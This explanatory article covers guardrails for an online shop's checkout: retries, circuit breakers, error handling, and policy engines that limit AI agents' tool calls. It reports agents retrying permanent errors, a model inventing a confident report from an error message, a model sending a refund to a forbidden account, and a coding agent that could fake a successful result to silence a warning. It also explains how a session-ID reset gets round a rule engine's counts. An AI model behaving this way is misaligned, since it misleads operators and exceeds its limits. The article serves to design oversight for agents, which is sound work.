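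Some of Brooker's readers proposed letting a breaker block only retries, so that first attempts always go through and a false alarm does much less harm. Brooker simulated 100 clients calling a service that failed at random, and compared no retries, three retries, retries behind a breaker, and retries limited by a token bucket. The breaker stopped all extra load at high failure rates, but it tripped at about half the intended failure rate because each client judged from its own small sample. When the same traffic came from 1,000 clients, the breakers tripped so early that the clients made almost no retries. Each token bucket, however, started full and too few failures occurred per client to empty it, so the clients retried almost without limit. The simulation did not model overload, when the difference would matter most.

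Brodie (2020), in *Five principles of circuit breakers*, published by the payment company Worldpay, argues for breakers on the grounds that they mainly protect the service, whereas timeouts mainly protect the caller. The metastable example supports this, since stopping all calls clears the provider's queue in 55 seconds and stopping only retries takes 140. But a retry budget keeps that queue from building up, and it never blocks a first attempt that would have worked. For the shop, which has one provider and limited knowledge of how it works, the budget seems the better first step. A breaker is easier to justify around something the shop can do without, such as product recommendations, where a false alarm does little harm.

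### When an AI agent does the retrying

An agent that calls tools can retry without any loop in its code, because the model decides what to do after each failure. The model's choice can depend on irrelevant details. In a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, two GPT models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first.

Retrying a permanent error is wasteful. In *ChromaFlow*, Mittal (2026) tested an agent system on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools. A version with more planning and more attempts at recovery answered 27 correctly, against 29 for the original. Its logs contained 282 mentions of tool failures, up from 170, and its estimated cost rose from about $197 to $232. Mittal blames retries of permanent errors, such as a missing file or an unavailable provider, which used up budget and gave the model no new information.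 The paper recommends a cap on retries for each task and tool, and a way to mark a failure as not worth retrying.

A difference of two questions could easily be chance, and the new version changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of retries alone. The diagnosis is still plausible, and a larger study found agents persisting in a similar way. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on software repairs in deliberately broken environments, for example with read-only source files. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agents on average had enough evidence of this after about 7.5 steps but then made another 39 tool calls, and 34% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Adding a tool for asking a human for help reduced that share to 6.7%.

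In the same study, the software around one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, automatically repeated a failed call up to twice, after one second and then two. It repeated only harmless queries and replaced anything else with a simple check that the environment was responding. In one test, the environment rejected two calls and then recovered. The automatic retries ran in all 102 tasks and the fault cleared every time, but the agent also recovered in all 102 without them. It solved 49 tasks without automatic retries and 46 with them, a difference well within chance. In another 101 runs, the environment had failed permanently, and neither retry worked.

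An extra retry layer seems to add little except steps when faults are short and the agent can see them. But an agent needs some persistence. When agents had a tool for asking for help, they gave up in ten runs on faults that were about to clear, and all ten runs failed.

The faults in these tests also affected one agent at a time and ended after a fixed number of calls, regardless of load. If several hundred agents lost the same service at once, their own retries could keep it overloaded even without an automatic retry layer. No agent would have enough information to detect this, so a gateway that handles all their calls would have to enforce the retry budget.

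## Making errors impossible to ignore

Timeouts, rate limits and circuit breakers all return an error to the program, which then determines what happens to the order. Suppose the provider hangs for ten minutes and every charge times out after one second, as it should, keeping 70 worker slots free throughout. If the checkout catches the error, ignores it and goes on to mark the order as paid, the shop ships 18,000 unpaid orders (30 per second × 600 seconds).

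### Notice, cause and default response

A system can stop code from continuing as if a failed operation had succeeded. It can keep the cause attached to an error as the error passes from one part of the system to another. It can also supply a default response, such as abandoning a purchase, when the code's author wrote none.

Checkout code that receives only "charge failed" cannot determine whether the cause was a declined card, a 429 error or a timeout, and each needs a different response.

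Even with all three in place, the response to an error can be wrong, because the right response depends on facts about the business. Suppose the system cancels every order whose charge returns an error. That works for a declined card, but some charges that time out go through anyway, and those customers would pay and receive nothing. Treating timed-out orders as paid would give away goods whenever a charge never reached the provider. Marking them as unknown avoids both mistakes, but someone has to know enough about payments to write that rule.

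### What mishandled errors did before coding agents

Programmers have long been bad at handling errors. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo et al., 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or lost data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software had detected a non-fatal error but handled it incorrectly. The same was true of 25% of the other 150 failures.

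| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
| It caught too many kinds of error and shut everything down | 8% |
| It contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment in place of a response | 2% |
| It was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault | 23% |
| It missed a complex situation that the programmers had not foreseen | 34% |
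| Nothing (the failure had another cause) | 8% |

In one case, the HBase database was splitting a large table. It deleted its record of the old part, and then a storage fault interrupted the split before the new parts existed. The error handler only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. The fix was to retry the split. In another case, a handler with a "TODO" comment left jobs hanging across a cluster of 4,000 machines, and an operator had to log in to each machine.

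Programmers had checked for the error in all but one of the cases, so the damage nearly always came from how the program responded to it. Yuan and colleagues credit the checking partly to Java, which forces programmers to deal with many errors and is the language of four of the five systems. The study covers only failures, however, so it doesn't show how often error handling works.

### Rules that apply before the program runs

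A Java method can declare that it may fail in certain ways, called checked exceptions. Any code that calls the method must either catch those exceptions or declare that it may raise them too. Otherwise the compiler, which translates the program into a form that a machine can run, rejects it. This function satisfies the rule:

```java
Receipt chargeOrDefault(Order order) {
    try {
        return provider.charge(order.card, order.total);
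    } catch (Exception e) {
        return new Receipt();
    }
}
```

`Exception` covers nearly every kind of error, so the function turns declined cards, timeouts and the programmer's bugs into an empty receipt. The calling code then marks the order as paid. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, lists broad `catch` blocks and optimistic return values among the typical ways such code fails quietly.

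In Rust, a function that can fail returns a `Result`, an ordinary value that holds either the function's output or an error. The caller must open the `Result` to use the output. But checkout code may only need to know whether a charge went through, and if it ignores the `Result`, the compiler just gives a warning.

A caller can also open a `Result` with `unwrap`, which crashes that part of the program if it finds an error. The compiler accepts this as handling the error. In November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots (Cloudflare, 2025). According to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, the program allowed at most 200 entries, well above the usual 60, and probably returned an error when the file exceeded that limit. Willison (2025) quotes an error message showing that the calling code had used `unwrap`. Cloudflare's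 network failed for about two hours and ten minutes. The program detected the error and crashed by default, but continuing with the previous file would probably have kept customers' sites online.

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare's network failed again, this time for about 25 minutes and for 28% of the applications behind it (Cloudflare, 2025). Some traffic still passed through an older program written in Lua, a language that doesn't check for missing values before the code runs. In a rare case, the program looked up a field of an object that didn't exist, and nobody had noticed the mistake for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the Rust version did not have the error. A strict compiler therefore prevents some outages, but the programmer still has to decide how the code should handle an error.

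A team can also add its own rules. Yuan and colleagues wrote a checker, Aspirator, which flags error handlers that are empty or only write to a log, contain a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment, or catch a broad class of errors and then shut the program down. Using it and fixing what it found would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems. It also found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine widely used systems.

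Some empty handlers are harmless. For example, a program may clear a variable, try to fill it, ignore any error and then check whether the variable is still empty. Aspirator gives no warning for that pattern. It gives none for `chargeOrDefault` either, because `return new Receipt()` is neither empty nor a log entry. A coding agent could add such a line to remove a warning about an empty handler.

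The shop can make a false success harder to write by having the function that marks an order as paid require a receipt that only the payment code can create. To fake a receipt, the agent would have to change the payment code, which the operators can keep in a repository that it cannot edit. Java would still accept `null`, a missing value, in place of the receipt, but a stricter language can reject that too.

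### Checking code that an agent runs at once

Some agents write code and run it immediately, so there is no build step to apply such rules in. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a compiler check before the code runs. A program in Scala, a language related to Java, contains a request in plain English and the required type of the result, such as a number or a list. When execution reaches the request, a model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if a person had typed it there. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist or returns the wrong type, none of it runs. The model receives the compiler's messages and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

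In one example, an account holds 100, and the model writes code that subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100. A language that checks types only at runtime would have subtracted the 50 before reaching the mistake.

This covers only the errors that a compiler can find, and the paper acknowledges that "Well-typed is not correct". For example, a snippet that charges a card and then fails to reach the shop's database would pass the check, but it would stop after taking the money.

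With LACUNA, it can also be unclear which request failed. When the last attempt fails, the request raises an exception containing the compiler's messages, but a `try` block around a large request also catches exceptions from smaller requests inside it. Zhao and colleagues therefore offer a second version that returns either the result or the messages as a value, so the program can handle each failure where it happens.

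The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for a set of hard research questions, averaging 0.7 retries per question. In simulated customer service for a shop, it rejected 22.4%. Across 392 customer-service tasks, the code-writing agent solved 76.0%, while an ordinary agent that called the same tools without writing code solved 90.0%. The paper describes this as "on par", but the gap is about 55 tasks. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 89% of its code rejected on telecom tasks and made little progress. The check keeps badly formed code from running, but a model that writes poor Scala needs more retries and leaves more tasks unfinished.

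### Having a model write the handlers

A model could later add error handling that programmers left out. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Java code from Android apps. The main difficulty is that an error often starts far from the code that has to handle it. In the paper's data, the functions involved in one error span 5.7 files on average.

CatchAll gives the model the chain of function calls around the code and a table, drawn from thousands of projects, of which errors tend to occur with which library calls. The model uses these to predict the type of error. CatchAll then finds the 20 most similar handlers in other projects and has the model turn them into a template and fill it in for the code at hand.

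In 1,000 cases, Tao and colleagues compared the predicted types and responses with what the apps' developers had written. They also ran 100 of the generated handlers against tests that trigger the error.

| Method, using GPT-4o | Handlers that passed their tests | Exact type of error | Overlap with the developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the code alone | 13 of 100 | 39.2% | 46.8% |
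| RepoCoder, which retrieves related code from the project | 25 of 100 | 40.2% | 48.0% |
| CatchAll | 29 of 100 | 53.6% | 60.1% |

The last column compares kinds of response, such as logging, retrying or passing the error on. CatchAll's lead of four handlers over RepoCoder could easily be chance, but its lead over the plain prompt probably isn't. Without the table of calls and errors, only 9 of CatchAll's handlers passed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

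Still, 71 of the 100 handlers failed, and a wrong handler can be worse than none. If the checkout has no handler, a timeout stops the purchase before the order is marked as paid. A generated handler that returns a default lets the purchase continue, so the order can be marked as paid despite the timeout. A shop that used such a tool on every function might notice fewer errors.

Models also make mistakes when they add code that raises errors. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a function that should raise an error containing a server's message and status code whenever a web request fails. The model put the check in the right place but used names for the message and status code that did not exist in the project, so the result did not compile. This kind of mistake is fairly safe because the compiler catches it before the program runs.

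### Default responses at run time

The checkout is written in Python, which has no checked exceptions, but an uncaught error still ends the operation. The web framework then normally sends the customer an error page and frees the slot.

| Mechanism | Errors it catches without the author's help | Default response | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, a program that starts and watches another | any error that ends the process | starts the process again | errors that the program catches, and hangs unless it also tests for them |
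| Database transaction, a group of changes that succeed or fail together | any crash or escaping error before the final save | undoes every change in the group | effects outside the database, such as a charge |
| Job queue that sets failed jobs aside | errors, crashes and hangs, because no report of success arrives | gives the job to another worker, then sets it aside after several failures | jobs that a worker wrongly reports as done |
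| Workflow engine, which saves the result of each step | crashes and escaping errors in any step | repeats the step, then continues from there | steps that return a wrong result |

A supervisor is the crudest of these. Suppose one purchase in 10,000 contains a gift code that crashes the checkout process, and a restart takes five seconds. At 30 purchases a second, the process crashes about every five and a half minutes, and the shop loses about 150 sales during each restart. A bug that affects 0.01% of purchases therefore loses the shop about 1.5% of them. If the framework caught the error within the request, the shop would lose only that one sale.

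Someone has to decide what belongs in a transaction, though a framework can open one for every request. Rolling back can also erase evidence of what happened. If the checkout saves its record of the charge in the same transaction as the order, a crash after the charge deletes that record while the provider keeps the money. The shop has to save the record in a separate transaction before it sends the charge.

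Queues have an advantage over the other mechanisms because they count silence as failure. If the worker doesn't report success in time, the queue hands out the job again. The shop could send its confirmation emails this way. But if the email service were down for an hour, up to 108,000 emails could end up among the failed jobs, and customers would get them only if somebody noticed and resent them.

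A workflow engine would suit a purchase with several steps, such as a reservation, a charge and a delivery order. After a crash, another worker reads the saved results and continues from there. If the crash comes after the charge but before the engine saves its result, the engine repeats the charge, so the step needs an idempotency key. If the step is `chargeOrDefault` and the charge fails, the engine saves the empty receipt as a success, and later steps use it even after a restart.

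*SPL* (2026), a workflow language for tasks that use AI models, illustrates which errors a runtime can detect on its own. It raises an error when a call exceeds fixed limits, such as its budget or the amount of text the model accepts. It detects a model's refusal by matching typical phrases. It also has an error type for made-up answers, but the runtime doesn't yet raise that error automatically, so the programmer has to add a step in which another model judges the answer.

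### A crash that restarting could not fix

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began with an unhandled error in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is within its quota. Ventrata, whose checkout and payment processing failed during the outage, reproduces Google's full report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
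| 29 May | Google adds a new kind of quota check, without error handling for missing values |
| 12 June, about 10:45 | a quota policy with blank fields enters the database and reaches every region within seconds |
| moments later | Service Control reads the blank fields and crashes, repeatedly, around the world |
| within 2 minutes | engineers begin to investigate |
| within 10 minutes | they identify the cause |
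| after about 25 minutes | a switch that turns off the new check is ready |
| within 40 minutes | the switch is in place everywhere, and smaller regions start to recover |

Some regions took much longer to recover. According to Google's preliminary timeline, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), all regions but one had recovered by 12:48, and the outage ended at 13:49. In the last region, the restarting programs overloaded their own database.

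Google had released the new code one region at a time, which normally exposes a fault before it spreads. But the faulty lines ran only for a new kind of policy, and no such policy existed during the release. When one arrived, it went to every region at once. Error handlers also run only when an error occurs, and Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests miss most of the handlers that agents write.

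Restarting clears a fault in a program's memory, but the blank fields were in the database, so each new copy read them and crashed again. The default response made the error very visible but did not repair it.

Google plans to make Service Control fail open. It also promised to roll out policy data gradually, keep new features off by default and improve its automatic analysis of error handling. Failing open is reasonable for a quota, since Google can tolerate some excess use for an hour, but it would be a bad default for checking that a customer has paid. Service Control could also have kept using the last policy it had read successfully, which would have left the quotas in force.

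Google posted its first public notice of the outage about an hour after the crashes began, because the status page depended on the systems that had failed. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost their own warning signals.

### Errors that reach nobody

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents failures that, unlike crashes, attracted no attention. They occurred in a personal assistant made of AI agents that Wu runs on a single computer. The system has about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 automated tests and 827 rule checks. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator showed no problem. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

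In one incident, the program that ran the rule checks read each check's code from one field in a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program ran empty code, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until Wu deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed. The program had also counted only checks that failed, not checks that crashed, so it reported that every rule held when many checks were not working.

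In other incidents, the cause of the error was lost. An evening summary failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Daytime jobs had used up the free quota at a backup model provider, and the provider's reply had included that information. One program wrapped the reply in a general 502 error, the next read only the short error text, and the last reduced that to a code and a phrase, so the alert Wu received didn't show what to fix.

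In the most unusual incidents, a language model received an error as if it were data. A bug in one job produced the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", and another mistake saved it among notes for a model to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to Wu as a routine report. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate output, so that they could not mix with the notes. A `Result` would also have helped, because the next step would have had to check whether it held an error or text before using it.

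A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. That share probably overstates how much better people are than tests at finding failures, because Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed. The study covers only one system, and Wu and an AI model classified the incidents without independent reviewers. It also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet.

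The shop's nearest equivalent to reading the output is to compare the orders marked as paid with the provider's list of charges. A separate program can do this every minute, regardless of how the checkout code handles errors. In the ten-minute hang, it would find the first 1,800 unpaid orders after one minute, and the shop could hold their deliveries.

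## Writing limits down so that a machine can enforce them

Every guardrail in the checkout depends on choices that somebody has to make and record. So far the shop's choices are spread across a prompt, several functions and a proxy's settings. A written policy collects them in a form that a monitor can apply and a person can read.

### What a complete limit states

Suppose the shop's manager writes "don't overload the payment provider" in the coding agent's instructions. No monitor can apply that sentence, and adding a number would settle only part of it. A complete limit states what the monitor counts, for whom, how much it allows, over what period, where it measures, what it does on a breach, what happens if the monitor itself fails, and who may change the limit. For the shop, that could look like this:

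```yaml
limit: calls_to_payment_provider
counts: every_call          # charges, fraud checks, refunds, retries
for: whole_shop             # all copies of all programs together
at_most: 45
period: any_1_second        # no reset when the clock ticks
measured_at: payment_proxy  # as the call leaves
on_breach: {wait_up_to: 0.2s, then: refuse, error: shop_limit}
if_counter_fails: {each_proxy_allows: 11}
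may_change: [operators]     # the coding agent may propose changes
```

The format is invented for this example, and a small program would have to translate it into the proxy's own settings. Each line specifies a detail that the manager's sentence left open.

| Part of the limit | Open question | What a wrong guess does |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Do refunds, fraud checks and retries count? | a limit on charges alone lets the total exceed the cap |
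| For whom | Each proxy, or the shop as a whole? | four proxies with 45 each allow 180 |
| How much | How many calls are too many? | 50 leaves no room for calls that bunch up on the way |
| Period | Any second, or each second on the clock? | a reset on the clock allows 90 calls in a fifth of a second |
| Where it measures | In the checkout or in the proxy? | a counter in the checkout misses other programs |
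| On a breach | Wait, refuse, or stop the program? | instant refusal turns away customers for no reason |
| If the monitor fails | Let calls through or refuse them? | refusing them stops all sales while the counter is down |
| Who may change it | Does that include the coding agent? | an agent told to remove errors could raise 45 to 450 |

The choice between making excess calls wait and refusing them matters even when average traffic is below the limit. With refunds, the shop sends about 34 calls a second, well below the limit of 45, but if calls arrive at random, some seconds bring many more. Each allowed call takes up one of 45 places for one second, so the formula that telephone engineers use for an exchange with 45 lines applies. By that formula, the limiter would refuse about 1.2% of calls, or some 36,000 a day. A place usually becomes free within a tenth of a second, so allowing calls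 to wait up to 0.2 seconds would let nearly all of these through.

The separate error name also lets the checkout distinguish a refused charge from a timeout. A charge that the proxy refused never left the shop, so the checkout can treat the order as unpaid, but after a timeout it has to mark the order as unknown.

### Which forms can express a rate or a duration

A rate or duration written in an agent's instructions or a program's constants is only an intended limit, but a gateway can enforce the limits set in its configuration. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources. In its tests, a gateway allowed each run 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, and limited each tool call to 120 seconds and the whole run to 2,100 seconds. The run needs limits on both calls and time. If every tool call hung until it timed out, 400 calls in a row would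 take more than 13 hours, but the deadline for the whole run would end it during the eighteenth call.

A gateway offers only the kinds of limit that its makers foresaw. If the shop wants a rule such as "refunds over $100 need a manager's approval", it could use a policy language, a small programming language for rules that a separate engine applies. The engine receives a description of each request and returns "allow" or "deny". Two common policy languages are Cedar, which AWS developed, and Rego, used by the open-source program Open Policy Agent. AWS applies Cedar rules in the gateway of AgentCore, its platform for AI agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and operations teams can write the rules without changing the agent's code.

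According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, standard Cedar policies evaluate only the current request. A rule can refuse any refund above $100, but it would allow a faulty loop to send a thousand refunds of $99. Policies can read the clock, so they can restrict refunds to office hours, but they cannot limit the number of refunds per hour.

Rego can compare any values that the request contains, as Open Policy Agent's *Policy Reference* shows. A rate limit in Rego therefore looks simple:

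```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if input.calls_last_second < 45
```

The rule is correct, but some other program has to count the calls and put the total into `input`. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports this limitation in a test of Open Policy Agent. The engine could approximate a rate limit with an external counter, but the check and the counter update did not happen as one step. Simultaneous calls can therefore exceed the limit, as they can when the proxies read and update a shared counter in separate steps. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the result stale authorization.

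Neither language can enforce a timeout. An engine that checks a call before it starts can refuse the next call after a deadline has passed, but it cannot end a call that is already hanging.

| Form | Can it express a rate? | Can it express a timeout? | What applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | yes, in words | yes, in words | nothing |
| Constants in the program | yes | yes | the code that uses them |
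| Gateway configuration | yes | yes | the gateway, on every call through it |
| Cedar | no | no | an engine that judges one request at a time |
| Rego | only with a count from elsewhere | no | an engine that judges the values it receives |
| Dogwood | yes, within one session | no | an engine that records earlier calls |

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

AWS released Dogwood, the last language in the table, in mid-2026. It extends Cedar with conditions on what an agent has already done. Like most rule languages for AI agents, it governs the calls that an agent makes to its tools, and it has no effect on a program that the agent wrote and somebody else runs. It would suit the shop if the shop added an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. In simplified form, a rule for that agent might be:

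```
forbid issue_refund
when count(requests to issue_refund, same account, last hour) > 3
```

The count includes the request under review, so the fourth refund within an hour is the first to fail. It also matters whether a rule counts requests or responses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up the responses to earlier transfers lets all three through because no responses have arrived yet, while a rule that adds up requests stops the third. Counting responses in a cap on calls to the payment provider would be worst when the provider hangs, because no responses would arrive and the count would stay at zero.

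Counting requests isn't always right either. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. This rule has to check for responses, because a check for requests would match the request being judged and refuse every transfer. Another example forbids transfers once the total reaches 3,000. With transfers of 1,000, the rule refuses the third, so only 2,000 ever moves. A reader could mistake 3,000 for the amount allowed, but allowing that much would require `>` instead of `>=`.

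Dogwood counts within a session, which is a group of calls that share an ID chosen by the caller. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, so the refund agent must not be able to choose its own session ID. The payment provider's cap covers all of the shop's purchases, so it shouldn't be counted by session. It fits better in the gateway's separate rate limiting setting, which AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes.

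A rule can cover at most 24 hours. *Tether* (2026), which describes a competing engine, gives the example of an agent that copies a confidential file and uploads the copy more than a day later, when the rule no longer covers the copying. Tether instead labels the data, and every copy inherits the label.

Cedar's rules are simple enough for a program to prove facts about a whole set of them, but Dogwood's conditions on history do not support these proofs. InfoQ adds that checking a rule can take longer as the log of events grows, and that the free version of the engine is for testing only.

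### Agent-C: rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which goes further than Dogwood in one respect. It checks each call against the rules while the model is still producing it, and if the call breaks a rule, it has the model produce another call. Its language has five kinds of rule.

| Rule | Meaning | Example for the shop's refund agent |
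|---|---|---|
| Forall | every call to a tool meets a condition | no refund exceeds $500 |
| Exists | some call to a tool happens during the run | the agent records a reason |
| Before | one call requires an earlier one | it verifies the customer before it refunds |
| After | one call requires a later one | after it locks an order, it unlocks it |
| Seq | two calls happen, in this order | it looks up an order, then closes the case |

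Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". The rule about verification becomes

∀t: refund(t, a) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: verified(t′, a)

This means that if the agent refunds order a at time t, it successfully verified the customer for the same order at some earlier time t′.

Suppose the model proposes to refund order 812 without having verified anyone. Agent-C adds this call to its record of the run and writes the record as a second formula. It gives both formulas to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 uses them to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rule. None can, because any later verification would come after the refund, so Agent-C discards the call without running it.

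If Agent-C has access to the probabilities with which the model chooses its words, it goes back to the point where the model named the tool and has the model choose again. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not expose all of these probabilities, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt to their models. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error message, which the model reads before its next attempt.

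The "After" rule shows the limits of this approach. When the agent locks an order, the solver accepts the call because the agent could still unlock the order later. If the agent then tries to finish without unlocking it, the check fails and the run ends in an error state with the order still locked. As the theory of safety properties predicts, the monitor can detect the violation but cannot make the agent unlock the order. Kamath and colleagues' proof that runs obey the rules covers only runs that end normally.

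The tests of Agent-C simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the customer tries to get something the rules forbid. The table shows how often each model followed all the rules without Agent-C.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Shop, hostile customer (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
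| Airline, hostile customer (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| All 199 | 77.4% | 83.7% |

With Agent-C, both models followed the rules 100% of the time in every group. The models also had the rules when they ran without Agent-C, so this is close to a direct comparison of intended and enforced limits. In one case, the prompt said that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card, but Sonnet 4.5 still tried to send it to the customer's PayPal account.

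The 100% compliance follows largely from the design, since Agent-C blocks any call that would break a rule. It shows that the software works and that the researchers translated the rules well, but it would mean little if the translation were bad. The models also completed slightly more tasks with Agent-C. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on the shop tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task completed by breaking a rule. Sonnet 4.5 still failed more than half of the airline tasks, even though it followed every rule.

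The checks also take time. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average instead of 333.

### AgentSpec: a choice of responses

A refusal is sometimes too crude a response. A rule in AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they hold:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
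check amount_over_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Here, a person has to approve the refund. The rule could also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the model reconsider. The condition `amount_over_100` is an ordinary Python function that somebody has to write, so the readable rule is only as reliable as that function.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, control a robot arm or drive a car. They report that it stopped over 90% of unsafe code. In their detailed results, the code agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 (79%), or 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. A person then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. With the rules in place, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6%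 to 54.3%. In the driving tests, the car obeyed the law in every run.

Those are good results, but the researchers consulted descriptions of the same kinds of risk while writing the rules. When Kamath and colleagues wrote AgentSpec rules for their own tests, the open models followed the policies in about 82% of cases on average, compared with 38% without any guardrail. AgentSpec competes with their own system, so the 82% may understate what AgentSpec's inventors could have achieved.

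### Tests on rates and time limits

These tests reveal little about the checkout's main problems. Agent-C's language has no clock or counter. Its rules can query other software, so a developer could supply a function that returns the number of refunds in the past hour, but the counting would then happen outside Agent-C, as it does with Rego. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, explains that simple logics of past events can express that something happened but have no arithmetic, so a rate over a moving window needs a richer logic. Dogwood builds on one of these richer logics.

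Some languages limit steps instead of seconds. One example rule in *Agentproof* (2026) requires an agent that fetches personal data to anonymise it within three steps. The researchers checked 15 such rules on 180 randomly generated runs. Steps are the wrong measure for a timeout, because a step that hangs for an hour still counts as one step.

Rule languages seem to have no test of rates and timeouts comparable to Agent-C's 199 tasks. Such a test would need many calls arriving at once and a service that slows down. The closest tests check particular mechanisms for counts and budgets. The engine in *Agent Control Protocol* started a cool-down after three refusals and then refused the next three requests. This shows that the rule works on requests made in sequence, but not whether it works under heavy load. *Token Budgets* (2026) repeated one overspending task ten times in each of several set-ups,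 with a budget of about half a cent. One version set aside the estimated cost of each call in advance and refused any call that would not fit. A version with a cruder estimate set aside too little when the prompt included tools.

### Who writes the policy

Most people who know what the rules should be do not write Rego or Dogwood, so companies use AI models to translate the rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that splits a document into single rules and sets aside those Dogwood cannot express. A model translates the rest and tries again if the compiler reports errors. The user receives each policy next to the sentence it came from, and a list of the sentences the tool could not translate. A request to act in the customer's best interest goes on that list because it describes no particular action. A ban on weekend transfers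 does too, because Dogwood cannot look up the day of the week.

A vague sentence is more dangerous when the tool translates it than when the tool fails to. "No more than three refunds an hour" could mean three per customer or three per account, and a model will write a valid rule for one of them. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends replacing words like "reasonable" with amounts and adding brackets to phrases such as "A or B and C".

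The evidence on how well models write such rules is encouraging but limited. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the Agent-C rules for the shop from the prose policy. A small model working under these rules scored the same as it had under the handwritten ones, with 100% obedience and 42.1% of tasks completed, but the test included only ordinary customers. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules. About 96% of the interventions by the robot rules were justified, but those rules missed 29% of the hazards. The driving rules worked in five of eight scenarios.

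A compiler finds misspelled names and broken syntax, but it can't check whether a rule does what the policy's owner meant. People can check that, even if they don't know the policy language, by looking at examples of runs the rule should allow and runs it should refuse. AWS's documentation has a table of such examples for most of its sample rules.

Suppose a model turns the shop's limit into "refuse a charge if the provider has answered 45 charges in the past second", and the provider takes 0.2 seconds to answer.

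| Example run | Right result | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 30 charges and 3 fraud checks, spread over a second | allow all | allow all |
| 45 charges within 0.3 seconds, another 0.3 seconds later | refuse the last | refuse the last |
| 46 charges at the same instant | refuse one | allow all |
| 40 charges and 6 fraud checks within half a second | refuse the last | allow all |

The draft looks correct in the first two runs. The third shows that the draft counts answers instead of calls, and the fourth shows that it leaves out fraud checks. How well a list of examples tests a draft therefore depends on its awkward cases, such as simultaneous calls and totals just over the limit.

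If the coding agent that wrote the checkout also writes the policy and the examples, all three may contain the same misunderstanding. An agent that doesn't classify a fraud check as a call to the provider would leave it out of both the rule and the examples, and every example would pass. A second model might catch this, but it would work from the same documents. The operators should therefore approve the policy, as they do the proxy's settings.

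The approver also needs facts that aren't in any file the agent can read. For instance, the provider's cap applies to the shop's whole account, so if the accounting department runs its own refund script on that account every Friday, 45 calls a second from the proxy may be too many.

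## Checking that the limits hold

Suppose a coding agent has changed the checkout to follow a written policy that the operators approved, and all the tests it supplied pass. A reviewer still has to decide whether the limits take effect. The agent's tests are weak evidence because, if it misunderstood a limit, they may repeat the mistake.

### Evidence that the agent did not produce

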